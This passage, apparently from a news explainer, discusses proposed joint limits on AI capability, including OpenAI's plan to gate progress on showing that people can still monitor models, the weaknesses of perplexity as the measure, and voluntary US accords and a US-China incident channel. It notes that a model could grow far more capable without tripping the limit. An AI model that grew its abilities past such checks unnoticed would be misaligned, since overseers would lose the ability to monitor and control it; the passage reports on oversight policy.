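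Any joint limit also needs a measure that works for every company. OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which would be raised as safety methods improve. To pass the first limit, a company would have to show that people can still monitor its models. OpenAI would base the limits mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. But InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without exceeding the limit. A limit might also have a magnet effect if companies see it coming and hurry to finish training before it applies.

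Governments have not agreed to slow AI development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September, supports internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. The Associated Press reported the same month that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. The US and China have agreed to hold further talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Like the conference call that US exchanges used in March 2020, the channel can carry news of a problem quickly, but someone on each side still has to decide to stop.
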